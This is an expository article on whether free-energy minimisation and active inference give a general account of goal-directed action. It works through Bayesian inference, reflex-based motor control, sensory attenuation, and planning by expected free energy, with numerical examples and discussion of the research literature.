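# Whether free-energy minimisation gives a general account of goal-directed action selection

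## Background: generative models, surprise and variational free energy

The free energy principle concerns systems, such as cells and animals, that are separable from their surroundings and keep returning to the same characteristic states. It holds that an observer can describe such a system as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations and, more exactly, as if it were minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the idea in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. Active inference is the family of models that grew out of it. In these models, an agent has a probabilistic picture of its world, which includes its goals as things it expects to happen, and it perceives, learns and acts by lowering free-energy quantities.

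Most theories of choice represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as utilities or rewards. Active inference represents both as probabilities. If this works for every agent that pursues goals, a single scheme covers a knee jerk, a chess move and a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Whether it works depends on several steps, some of them contested. The first is ordinary statistics and is not in dispute.

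### Beliefs about hidden states

An agent receives an observation *o* and has to work out the hidden state *s* that caused it. A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations and hidden states, and over actions as well if the modeller includes them. As Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'*, such a model always splits into a prior and a likelihood. The prior p(s) is the probability of each hidden state before any observation. The likelihood p(o|s) is the probability of the observation if that state holds.

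*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) works through the example of a medical test. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test comes back positive for 95% of the ill and, wrongly, for 15% of the healthy. A patient tests positive. The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1485. Their sum, 0.158, is the overall probability p(o) of a positive result, which statisticians call the model evidence. Dividing 0.0095 by 0.158 gives about 0.06, which is the posterior p(s|o), the probability of the hidden state (illness) given the observation (a positive test). So the patient is still very probably healthy, although many people would guess that the chance of illness is near 95%.

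The surprisal of an observation, often just called "surprise" in the literature, is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p(o). The positive result has a surprisal of −ln 0.158, or about 1.85 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A negative result has probability 0.842 and a surprisal of only 0.17. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives a more vivid example of high surprisal, seeing an elephant in an office. Surprisal is distinct from the feeling of surprise, and it depends on the model as well as the event. If the model assumes that half the clinic's patients have the disease, the same positive result has probability 0.55 and surprisal 0.60.

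The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of q from p is the sum, over all states, of q(s) ln [q(s)/p(s)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p usually changes the value, so the divergence is not a true distance.

### Free energy as a bound on surprisal

With two hidden states, anyone can compute the posterior on the back of an envelope. Larger models make this hopeless. De Vries gives the case of 80 unknown quantities with ten possible values each: the sum for p(o) then has 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The agent starts from some trial belief q(s) and adjusts it so as to lower a score, the variational free energy:

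F(q) = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

The agent can compute the right-hand side without knowing p(o), because it has its own belief q and its generative model gives the joint probability of each hidden state and the observation it received.

By the product rule of probability, p(o, s) equals p(s|o) × p(o). Substituting this into the formula gives

F(q) = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ) − ln p(o)

The KL term cannot be negative. Free energy therefore never falls below surprisal, and it equals surprisal exactly when the trial belief q is the true posterior. The same product rule also allows the split p(o, s) = p(o|s) × p(s), and with it

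F(q) = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s)

The first term is the belief's complexity, which measures how far it has moved from the prior. The sum after the minus sign is its accuracy, which measures how well the states it favours predict the observation. A belief has low free energy when it accounts for the observation without moving further from the prior than the observation warrants. The table applies this to four beliefs a patient might hold after the positive test, with figures in nats and rounded.

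| Belief that the patient is ill | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | −1.90 | 1.91 | 0.06 |
| 1% (the prior, unchanged) | 0.00 | −1.88 | 1.88 | 0.03 |
| 6% (the posterior) | 0.06 | −1.79 | 1.85 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 4.18 | −0.14 | 4.32 | 2.48 |

The patient who jumps to 95% explains the test result almost perfectly, but this belief has a high complexity term. The top row shows what happens when an agent can hold only certainties, "ill" or "healthy". It will settle on "healthy", because certainty of illness would score 4.66, and it will be left with an excess of 0.06 that further calculation cannot remove. Practical methods usually restrict the trial belief in a similar way, for instance to bell curves, so their results only approximate the posterior.

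The term "variational free energy" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula appears as an energy minus an entropy. Machine learning researchers reverse its sign and call the result the evidence lower bound, and their use of it does not depend on a theory of life.

Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, but so is surprisal plus any non-negative quantity. This particular bound is useful because an agent can evaluate it without knowing p(o), and because minimising it over beliefs yields the posterior, or the closest approximation the agent can represent. Someone who argues that organisms must keep surprisal low, and therefore must minimise variational free energy, still has to explain why they must minimise this bound rather than another.

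### What a change of belief leaves alone

In the first of the two splits above, the surprisal term, −ln p(o), does not contain q. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* states explicitly that surprisal is constant with respect to the belief. A patient whose belief moves from 95% to 6% lowers free energy from 4.32 to 1.85 entirely by correcting a bad approximation, while the test result remains just as improbable. Good perception can therefore lower free energy to the surprisal of the data but no further, so the common description of a brain as "minimising surprise" by perceiving well is loose at best.

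An agent might revise its generative model, for example after learning that the disease is more common than it had thought, and the new model would assign the old result a different surprisal. If the model stays fixed, the agent can change surprisal only by acting to change later observations. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that the derivation of approximate inference assumes a fixed surprisal and that this assumption no longer holds once an agent selects what it will observe. In *A free energy principle for the brain*, Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006) had already described two ways for a system to lower its free energy. It can change the distribution it encodes, which they identify with perception, or change how it samples its environment, which they identify with action.

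The patient's next test result would have a surprisal of 0.17 nats if negative and 1.85 nats if positive. Successful treatment would make a negative result more likely, but so would swapping in a healthy friend's blood, and the surprisal of the test result alone does not distinguish the two. The example shows that lowering surprisal amounts to pursuing a goal when the model assigns high probability to what the agent wants, which here is health and not just a negative test. Active inference therefore also uses its probabilities to represent what the agent wants, and the statistics of inference do not by themselves justify this interpretation.

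The formulas above also do not guarantee that an agent that minimises free energy will succeed, because it computes surprisal under its own generative model, which may be a poor match for the process that produces its observations. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* asks how anyone knows that such an agent will do well in a given environment. For example, a patient who is wrong about how common the disease is can minimise free energy perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

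### The principle and the models

People often use "free energy principle" and "active inference" interchangeably, which makes both harder to assess. The free energy principle is a claim about which systems an observer can describe in a certain way. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say that many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist, and that theirs reverses the question: "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to derive the path of a ball but doesn't explain how to throw one. They say that the free energy principle, as a piece of mathematics, is not falsifiable.

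To build an active inference model, a researcher specifies particular hidden states, a likelihood, a prior and a set of preferences, then computes what the agent will do. The model can be wrong about how a rat or a person behaves. Friston and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a specific generative model as a commitment to a specific, falsifiable theory.

The free energy principle has become more general over time. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, divide its history into two phases. From 2006 the argument was heuristic. Living things have to resist disorder, so they have to keep their long-run average surprisal low. They cannot compute that average, so they minimise free energy instead. From about 2012 Friston and others rebuilt the argument on the physics of noisy systems. It now required a boundary that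 separates the system statistically from its environment (a Markov blanket) and a probability distribution over states that no longer changes with time (a steady-state density). This extended a hypothesis about brains to anything that lasts, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives rocks, trees and societies as examples.

How closely the models depend on the principle is less settled. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) regard active inference as a direct corollary of the principle, yet they also describe "an additional move" for planning. Variational free energy is a function of observations, and an agent comparing plans does not have the observations yet, so the models score plans by a related quantity, expected free energy. De Vries distinguishes two roads to active inference. The high road derives it from the physics of self-organising systems,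 while the low road starts from the rules of probability and treats free-energy minimisation as a sound way to engineer an agent. A robot designer on the low road can use the models without taking a position on what every persisting system must do, so a robot that works well is weak evidence for the principle.

### Three things "a general account" could mean

Someone who calls free-energy minimisation a general account of goal-directed action might be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

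The weakest version of the claim is that free-energy minimisation is a general notation. For any goal-directed behaviour, a modeller can find a generative model and a set of preferences under which minimising free-energy quantities produces that behaviour. Modellers can test this by trying to write a reward-seeker or an optimal planner in the required form and checking whether anything is lost. But if they may choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour, the notation may rule out nothing, just as a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite set of points with distinct horizontal positions without explaining them.

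A much stronger claim is that, as a general theorem, selecting actions by minimising free energy follows from the conditions for a system to persist. The evidence for this claim is a proof, so its assumptions and steps need checking, including the step from present observations to future ones. If the principle covers rocks, then whatever follows from persistence alone is also true of rocks, and a further premise is needed to explain how an animal weighs up alternatives.

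A further claim is that free-energy minimisation is a general explanation, meaning that it predicts how real agents choose, or identifies why they choose as they do, better than the available rival accounts. Only experiments can show this, and their evidence is strongest when researchers fix the generative model before looking at the choices. A result for one species on one task would also have to extend to other species and tasks before the explanation could be called general.

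## Acting to make present predictions come true

To bring free energy below the surprisal of its present data, an agent has to act. The early active inference models, which run in continuous time, use the simplest rule available for this: belief and action both move in whatever direction reduces the same variational free energy. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, write it as a pair of equations. Stripped to essentials, with *m* for the agent's best estimate of a hidden state and *a* for its action, they are

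dm/dt = −∂F/∂m

da/dt = −∂F/∂a

The belief equation is ordinary inference carried out gradually. The full version has an extra term because the estimate covers a short stretch of trajectory (position, velocity, acceleration and so on) and has to keep changing while the thing it tracks moves.

Action does not appear in F directly. It can lower F only by changing the sensory reading *s*, so the action equation becomes

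da/dt = −(∂s/∂a) × π × (s − m)

The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent senses and what it predicts. The factor π is the sensor's precision, the inverse of its error variance, so a thermometer whose errors have a variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4. The factor ∂s/∂a is the effect of the action on the reading. If the agent had the wrong sign for this factor, its actions would move the reading away from its prediction. Friston and colleagues later reached a similar pairing from the physics of noisy systems, where a system's internal and active states both follow gradients of one free energy.

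### A body at 35 degrees

Suppose an animal estimates its own temperature. Its prior has a mean of 37, its sensor reads 35, and both have a precision of 1. Leaving out constants, and treating the belief as a single best estimate,

F = ½[(s − m)² + (m − 37)²]

If the animal cannot act, its belief settles at m = 36, where the two pulls balance. F is then 1, down from 2 when the belief was at 35 or 37. The remaining 1 is the surprisal of a reading of 35 under this model, again omitting constants.

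If the animal can now warm itself, s = 35 + a. The reading starts below the belief, so the action grows and raises the reading. The higher reading pulls the belief down less, so the belief rises too. Both settle only at 37, where F = 0 and a = 2. This is negative feedback with a set point of 37, so if a draught cools the animal by another degree, making s = 34 + a, the same rule raises the action to 3.

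The prior has worked as a goal, though nothing in the equations marks it as one. It works as a goal because it is the one quantity that stays put while the belief and the reading move. An animal that could also revise its prior might bring F to zero by coming to expect 35. (Whether such a prior deserves to be called a desire is a separate question.)

Precision decides how hard each side pulls. With π for the sensor and ρ for the prior,

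F = ½[π(s − m)² + ρ(m − 37)²]

and an animal stuck at 35 settles on m = (35π + 37ρ)/(π + ρ). The last column of the table is the rate at which its temperature starts to rise from there once it can act, which is π(m − s).

| Sensor precision π | Prior precision ρ | Belief while stuck at 35 | Initial rate of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 36.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 35.2 | 1.8 |
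| 0.1 | 1 | 36.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

In every row but the last, the body eventually reaches 37. The precisions change how fast it gets there and what the animal believes in the meantime. In the last row, the prior has no weight, so the animal perceives its temperature correctly and does nothing about it, because only a gap between belief and reading can drive action. A precise sensor makes the gap needed for action small, as in the third row, but that gap cannot be zero while the goal is unmet.

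Robots built on this rule show the same bias. In *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020), increasing either the precision of the prior or a separate parameter pulls the controller's estimate further towards the target. With that parameter at 8, the estimate lies close to the target and far from where the robot actually is. At 0.1, it stays near the true trajectory. The high setting also makes the controller more aggressive, so the robot overshoots and oscillates. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) lists the biased estimate among the standard controller's practical limitations and presents a version without it, which performed better on a simulated arm with two degrees of freedom and a real one with seven. The bias is therefore specific to one way of coding goals.

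### Movement as a reflex

For animals, the theory needs something in the body that turns a prediction error into the right muscular force. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that the spinal reflex does this. The reflex responds to proprioceptive signals, which carry information about the position and movement of the body's own parts. In a knee jerk, a tap on the tendon stretches the muscle, sensors detect a lengthening that no descending signal predicted, and motor neurons contract the muscle until the sensors' output returns to normal. On their account, a voluntary movement starts with a change in the brain's prediction rather than in the muscle's length. This creates the same kind of mismatch, which the same circuit cancels by contracting the muscle.

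The reflex circuit therefore already supplies the factor ∂s/∂a. In optimal control theory, the main rival, the brain needs an inverse model to work out muscle commands from a desired outcome, and it chooses among commands by minimising a cost. Adams and colleagues replace the cost with prior beliefs about the trajectory. They say little about where those beliefs come from, beyond suggesting that some are innate and most are learned. The term "prediction" is slightly misleading. Parr, Ramstead and Friston point out in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* that it refers to what the senses should be registering now, and not necessarily to a forecast.

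Adams and colleagues argue that the descending signals are predictions. They reason that a prediction of a movement's consequences should depend on the position of the limb, whereas a command to a muscle should not. They cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started, but they concede that such stimulation is unnatural and the method controversial. Their main evidence is anatomical. The descending motor connections resemble those thought to carry predictions down the visual system, except in the cortical layers where the fibres originate.

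This supports an account of movement that others had developed without free energy, the equilibrium point hypothesis, in which the brain sets the threshold at which a muscle's reflex begins to act and leaves the forces to the reflex. In active inference, the descending signal also specifies a whole trajectory and carries a precision, which sets the strength of the reflex. Parr and colleagues explain the brisk reflexes that follow damage to the tract from cortex to spinal cord by proposing that the tract normally keeps this precision low. Equilibrium point theorists instead attribute the muscle stiffness that follows a stroke to a lowered threshold. The clinical signs alone do not show which explanation is right.

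A movement can cancel a prediction error without being goal-directed in the sense of aiming at an outcome the agent wants. *Active inference unifies intentional and conflict-resolution imperatives of motor control* simulates an arm that bends at the elbow to reach a target 60 degrees away. The same scheme also produces movements that have no target and only bring sight and proprioception back into agreement.

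### An agent that writes

The best-known demonstration of the scheme is a simulated arm that produces something like handwriting, which Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023) explain in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*. The agent's generative model has to account for what a writer would see and feel, so its hidden states include the angles of the arm's joints and how fast they are changing. At a higher level of the model, a set of abstract states follows the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. Each state rises to a peak and then gives way to the next.

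*The phantastic organ* illustrates a version with six such states, each with its own location in the space around the agent. While a state is at its peak, the model represents the finger as being pulled towards that location by an imaginary spring. The model predicts the joint sensations such a spring would produce, and action applies the forces needed to produce them. The finger visits the locations in turn, and on a page that slides to the left its path looks like a string of *j*s and *a*s. The same model can also recognise writing by inferring the movement from visual input alone, like the input an agent would get from watching another agent write.

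The model produces impressively fluent movement without a list of muscle commands, but the modellers specified the six locations, the order of the visits, the imaginary springs and the sliding page. The agent does not choose whether to write or what to write. Parr and colleagues say that such dynamics are closer to those of a central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces rhythms such as walking, than to purposeful behaviour.

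### Turning down the senses

Just before a person presses a finger down, the finger is still, and the brain has good sensory evidence of this. If the brain gives that evidence its full weight, it will correct the prediction "I am pressing" before the reflex can fulfil it. In the temperature example this only slowed things down, because the prior stayed at 37 for as long as necessary, but an intended movement is brief. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that the brain lowers the precision of sensory evidence during movement, so that the biased prediction persists until the movement makes it true.

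Brown and colleagues simulate an agent that presses one part of its body against another. Proprioception registers only the force the agent generates, while touch registers that force plus any external one. A parameter sets how much sensory precision falls as the force the agent believes it is generating rises. With the parameter at 6, the agent presses cleanly and senses the press accurately. Brown and colleagues describe a failure of movement at 2, although their sweep across settings shows the force there at about half its maximum.

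Brown and colleagues also simulated a known illusion. When people feel a force on a finger and try to reproduce it by pressing on that finger themselves, they press too hard, as though their own touch felt weaker. The simulated agent did the same, and its errors resembled published human data. People with schizophrenia reproduce the force more accurately. To imitate this, the researchers removed the attenuation and raised the precision of the agent's other beliefs so that it could still move. The agent then matched forces well but inferred that something was pushing back whenever it pressed, which the researchers compared to a delusion of outside control.

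This account explains a lot with one parameter, but it depends on an added assumption. Brown and colleagues equate the felt strength of a touch with the lower 90% confidence bound on the estimated force. Lower precision widens the confidence interval, which lowers the bound, so the touch counts as weaker. If this is right, self-touch should feel weaker because people sense it less precisely.

Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, measured attenuation and gating separately. Twenty-four people compared pairs of taps on the left index finger. They triggered some of the test taps with their right hand, and a motor delivered the others, while the left arm was either still or moving. With the left arm still, a self-triggered tap of 2 newtons felt about a quarter of a newton weaker than an external one, with no detectable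 loss of precision in people's judgements. Moving the left arm made judgements of both kinds of tap less precise but made the taps feel only slightly weaker. The two effects did not interact or correlate across people.

This counts more against the explanation of the illusion than against the underlying idea. Precision does fall for a moving limb, roughly as the theory requires, but it does not fall when a moving hand touches a resting one, which is when the illusion occurs.

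In the main rival theory, the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the touch and then discounts it. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, found weakened sensation even when the fingers unexpectedly failed to meet, which they take as support for prediction. Brown and colleagues cite the same result against the version of the theory in which a touch feels weak because it matches the prediction, since here the prediction failed. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, have since modelled the force-matching task. If the brain discounts touch by a noisy prediction, people's direct presses should vary more from trial to trial than forces they set with a slider or joystick. New and older data confirmed this,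 and the best-fitting model divided the sensation by an amount that did not depend on the sensation's size. Valè and colleagues count this as evidence against accounts in which movement dulls touch without predicting it. Critics also dispute the prediction account, for example in *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, so the illusion is currently weak support for either side.

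The equations also create a difficulty, because the same sensory precision both lets the senses correct a belief and multiplies the error that drives action. In the fourth row of the table, lowering that precision to 0.1 leaves the animal believing it is almost warm enough, but it warms at a fifth of the original rate. Attenuation has to be strong enough to preserve the intention while leaving enough weighted error to drive the reflex.

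### Where the rule stops

A hiker with a body temperature of 35 degrees would have to cross a windy ridge to reach a hut, getting colder before getting warmer. The action rule responds to the current slope of free energy, so it opposes every step that lowers the temperature reading. The estimates of velocity and acceleration extend a short way into the future, but only along one trajectory, and the rule never compares crossing the ridge with staying put and shivering. A modeller could write the crossing into the prior, as in the handwriting example, but the planning would then be done by the modeller and not by the action rule.

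The rule also would not make the hiker stop to look at a map. Looking does not change the hiker's body temperature, and present free energy is not lowered by an observation the hiker has yet to make.

Besides the handwriting simulation, Parr and colleagues describe one that avoids the problem by adding a layer. An arm has to touch whichever of three spheres is black, and the black one changes from time to time. A model that works in discrete steps compares several sequences of points the hand might visit, picks one, and passes its points to a continuous model of the older kind, whose reflexes move the arm. The discrete model compares the sequences by their expected free energy. As Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, this quantity averages over outcomes the agent might yet observe and favours those from which it would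 learn something.

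## Choosing between plans by expected free energy

To compare crossing the ridge with staying put, the hiker has to predict where each series of steps would lead and then rank the results. Active inference models that plan usually divide time into steps and the world into a finite number of states. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, brought the scattered versions of this scheme together, and van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, reduced it to its essentials. In these models, a policy is a fixed sequence of future actions, such as "look, then open the left door". (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a rule that assigns an action to each state.)

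### The algorithm

The agent's model has a likelihood p(o|s) and an initial belief p(s), as in the medical test. It also has transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a preference distribution p_C(o), which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants.

Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the other three parts. Their agent therefore assigns two probabilities to the same observation, one for how strongly it expects the observation and one for how strongly it wants it. In the temperature example, a single prior at 37 degrees represented both expectation and preference, which biased the animal's perception. With the two kept separate, the agent's goals do not affect where it believes it is.

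At each time step, the agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It updates its belief about the current state. It carries its last belief through the transition probabilities for the action it took, then weights each state by the likelihood of the new observation: q(s_t) ∝ p(o_t|s_t) × Σ p(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) q(s_{t−1}), with the sum over the previous states.
2. For each policy π, it applies the transition probabilities again and again to predict future states, q(s|π).
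3. It turns these into predicted observations, q(o|π) = Σ p(o|s) q(s|π).
4. It computes the expected free energy G of each future step and adds up the steps.
5. It converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax function, P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)), so policies with a lower G are more likely.
6. It draws a policy at random from these probabilities, carries out the first action and discards the rest. Then it waits for the next observation and starts again.

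The agent first applies Bayes' rule, which an agent with a larger model approximates by minimising variational free energy. Which policy the agent chooses then depends on each policy's expected free energy, G.

Some versions add two more terms to the exponent in step 5. One represents habit and makes familiar policies more probable. The other is the variational free energy of each policy given past observations. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that this second term matters only when habit makes future moves depend on past ones. Suppose an agent almost always goes left twice or right twice. If its observations suggest that it has just gone left, the second term makes it more likely to go left again. This requires the odd assumption that the agent has forgotten its last move and has to infer it.

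### Two ways to split the score

For a single future step, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, start from

G(π) = E[ ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

Expected free energy resembles variational free energy, but E averages over observations as well as states. p̃ is a version of the generative model biased so that preferred outcomes are probable.

The product rule splits p̃(o, s) into p_C(o) × p̃(s|o). The second factor is the biased model's posterior. The derivation replaces it with q(s|o, π), the belief the agent would hold if it followed the policy and observed *o*. The result is

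G(π) ≈ −E[ ln p_C(o) ] − E[ KL( q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π) ) ]

The first term is the expected surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, so it is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. A policy can therefore score well by leading to preferred outcomes, by revealing information about the hidden state, or both.

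The other decomposition follows from Bayes' rule, under which q(s|o, π) / q(s|π) equals p(o|s) / q(o|π). The information gain is therefore the entropy (average surprisal) of the predicted observations, minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Substituting this gives

G(π) = KL( q(o|π) ‖ p_C(o) ) + E[ H( p(o|s) ) ]

where H stands for entropy. The first term is called risk, and it measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe in each state. These two forms are exactly equal as long as the agent computes q(s|o, π) by Bayes' rule.

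Many papers define preferences over hidden states instead and write p̃(o, s) as p(o|s) × p̃(s). Ambiguity stays the same, but risk becomes KL( q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s) ). Replacing p̃(s|o) with q(s|o, π) now makes a difference. If p_C gives the outcome probabilities that the preferred states would produce, the state version exceeds the outcome version by the average KL divergence of q(s|o, π) from p̃(s|o). Millidge and colleagues describe the replacement as assuming only that inference succeeded. That is fair when preferences concern outcomes, but when they concern states, the two posteriors can differ even if the agent infers perfectly, because q(s|o, π) takes the predicted distribution over states as its prior, while p̃(s|o) takes the preferred one.

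For example, suppose an animal wants to be warm with probability 0.9 and expects to be warm with probability 0.5. Its thermometer is broken and reads "warm" half the time at any temperature. Its risk over states is 0.51 nats, and it can lower this by warming up. Its risk over outcomes is zero, because the distribution of readings would be the same if it were warm with probability 0.9. Minimising risk over outcomes therefore gives it no reason to warm up.

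### Two doors and a cue

Food is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. The agent can open the left door, look at a cue that always indicates the correct door, or wait and see a blank wall. Its preference distribution assigns 0.6 to food and 0.1 each to an empty door, a left cue, a right cue and a blank wall. The table shows the scores in nats, computed before rounding.

| Action | Predicted observations | Expected surprisal under preferences | Information gain | G | Probability |
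|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | food 0.5, empty 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Look at the cue | left cue 0.5, right cue 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| Wait | blank 1.0 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.13 |

For the door, the expected surprisal is half of −ln 0.6 plus half of −ln 0.1. Opening it settles where the food is just as well as the cue does, since an empty left door means the food is on the right, so both gain ln 2, or 0.69. The door wins because it might also contain food. Without the information gain, looking and waiting would tie at 2.30. The agent still waits about one time in eight, although waiting achieves nothing, because a softmax gives every policy some probability. (If the agent could also open the right door, each door would have a probability of 0.38, looking 0.16 and waiting 0.08.)

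In this example, the state and the action together fix the observation, so ambiguity is zero and risk alone gives the same scores. If the cue were right only 80% of the time, the predicted observations would not change, but looking would have an ambiguity of 0.50 and its score would rise to 2.11. If the cue were no better than a coin toss, looking would score 2.30, the same as waiting.

Risk is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the preference distribution, even if that leaves the favourite outcome uncertain. Certain food would score −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Suppose a box contained food with probability 0.6 and produced each of the other four observations with probability 0.1, depending on a hidden state. Opening it would score zero, so the agent would choose the box over certain food. Preferences in this scheme therefore work differently from ordinary rewards, and a modeller has to account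 for this when choosing the numbers.

If the agent looks and sees the left cue, it becomes certain of the food's location and has nothing left to learn. Opening the left door now scores 0.51, and every other option scores 2.30. With both doors available, the agent opens the correct one with probability 0.67.

For longer policies, most implementations treat the steps as independent and add up their scores, so the prediction for the second step doesn't account for what the first would reveal. "Open left, then open left again" scores 0.71 twice, or 1.43. This counts the information gain of 0.69 twice, although the second opening would reveal nothing new. Scored as a whole, the policy would get 2.12.

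The worked example in van Oostrum and colleagues has the same oddity. An agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm. The agent's most probable two-move policy is to go to the cue and stay there, at 0.091, while going to the cue and then to an arm has a probability of 0.083 for each arm. Adding up the policies by their first move gives 0.30 for the cue, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for the centre. (The example also gives different probabilities to "right arm, then centre" and "right arm, then right arm", although the stated model keeps an agent in an arm once it has entered.) Once the agent has seen the cue, it scores its policies again, and the correct arm becomes the most probable move. The sensible sequence therefore comes from replanning, because "go to the arm the cue indicates" is a contingent plan, which no fixed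 sequence can represent.

### Learning the model's own probabilities

The agent at the doors knew how its world worked and was unsure only of its current state. An agent that also has to learn the probabilities in its model can keep a count for each combination of state and observation. After each observation, it adds to that observation's count for each state in proportion to its belief that it was in that state. It then estimates the probability of an observation in a given state as that observation's share of the state's counts. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities.

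In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) write the score of such an agent as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Novelty is the expected information gain about the model's parameters, or how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the probabilities themselves. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes produces food, and the agent starts with one count for food and one for nothing. Another pull has a novelty of 0.19 nats. With ten counts for each, the agent still gives food a probability of one half, so the outcome is just as hard to predict, but the novelty of another pull is only 0.02 nats because the agent has little left to learn about the lever. An agent with a novelty term therefore favours states it has rarely visited and loses interest in them as the counts build up.

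Friston and colleagues demonstrate the full score on a puzzle with three coloured balls, where the agent can see only one ball at a time. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball. An agent that knew this rule and planned two moves ahead first inspected the centre ball, which was red, then the left ball, which was also red, and answered red. It then inspected the right ball while repeating its answer. This could not help it answer, but it looked anyway because of the information it would gain.

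To let an agent discover such a rule, they add a third kind of information gain, about which of several candidate models is correct. They apply it only to the next action, because evaluating it over a sequence of actions would require the agent to update its parameters after each imagined observation.

Low variational free energy does not guarantee that an agent will achieve the goal encoded in its expected free energy. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) trained simulated agents to drive around a track without touching the walls. The agents chose actions by expected free energy, which included a preference against touching walls. When they learned their initial beliefs, likelihood and transitions together, they generally ended up repeating a single turn, with internal states unrelated to what they sensed, so the researchers had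 to supply the likelihood from sampled data. Even then, agents that predicted their next observation well, and so had low variational free energy, were hardly better at avoiding walls. The correlation between variational free energy and success ranged from 0.02 to −0.11, depending on model size and the measure used. A few agents had very low variational free energy and almost no success, presumably because an agent stuck against a wall can predict its sensations easily. Excluding agents with success rates below 2% strengthened the correlation to between −0.10 and −0.33.

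### The cost of planning ahead

The number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon. With three actions, there are 3 policies of one step, 9 of two steps and 59,049 of ten. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025) uses a door-and-key puzzle on a four-by-four grid, in which an agent with five actions plans 22 steps ahead. This gives about 2.4 quadrillion policies. Planning for each possible observation as well would be infeasible, because the agent's field of view can take about 5^49 forms.

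Earlier remedies included tree search, recursive branching and dynamic programming. Several recent schemes use message passing on a factor graph, a diagram that breaks a joint probability distribution into small factors linked by the variables they share. Each factor passes its neighbours a summary of what it implies for a shared variable, and they combine the summaries they receive with their own. Nuijten and colleagues give an example with four variables that take ten values each. Finding the distribution of one variable by brute force takes a sum of about a thousand terms, while message passing takes a few hundred. A plan is a chain of similar factors, with one group per time step, so the computation needed for a pass along it grows in proportion to the horizon. The agent gets a probability for each action at each step without scoring whole policies.

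Expected free energy does not fit easily into this framework, because it contains entropies of the agent's own predictions, which the messages are supposed to compute. A reformulation can also change what the agent pursues. The agent in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) sought certainty whether or not the outcomes were preferred.

Nuijten and colleagues' 2025 scheme adds two factors to each future time step, one favouring states with unambiguous observations and the other favouring actions that leave the next state more uncertain. The variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the policies, plus a complexity term and a constant. The researchers chose the extra factors to produce this result, so it may not count as deriving expected free energy from variational free energy. Because the factors depend on the agent's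 predictions, the algorithm computes them from the previous round of messages and repeats the process, which is not guaranteed to converge.

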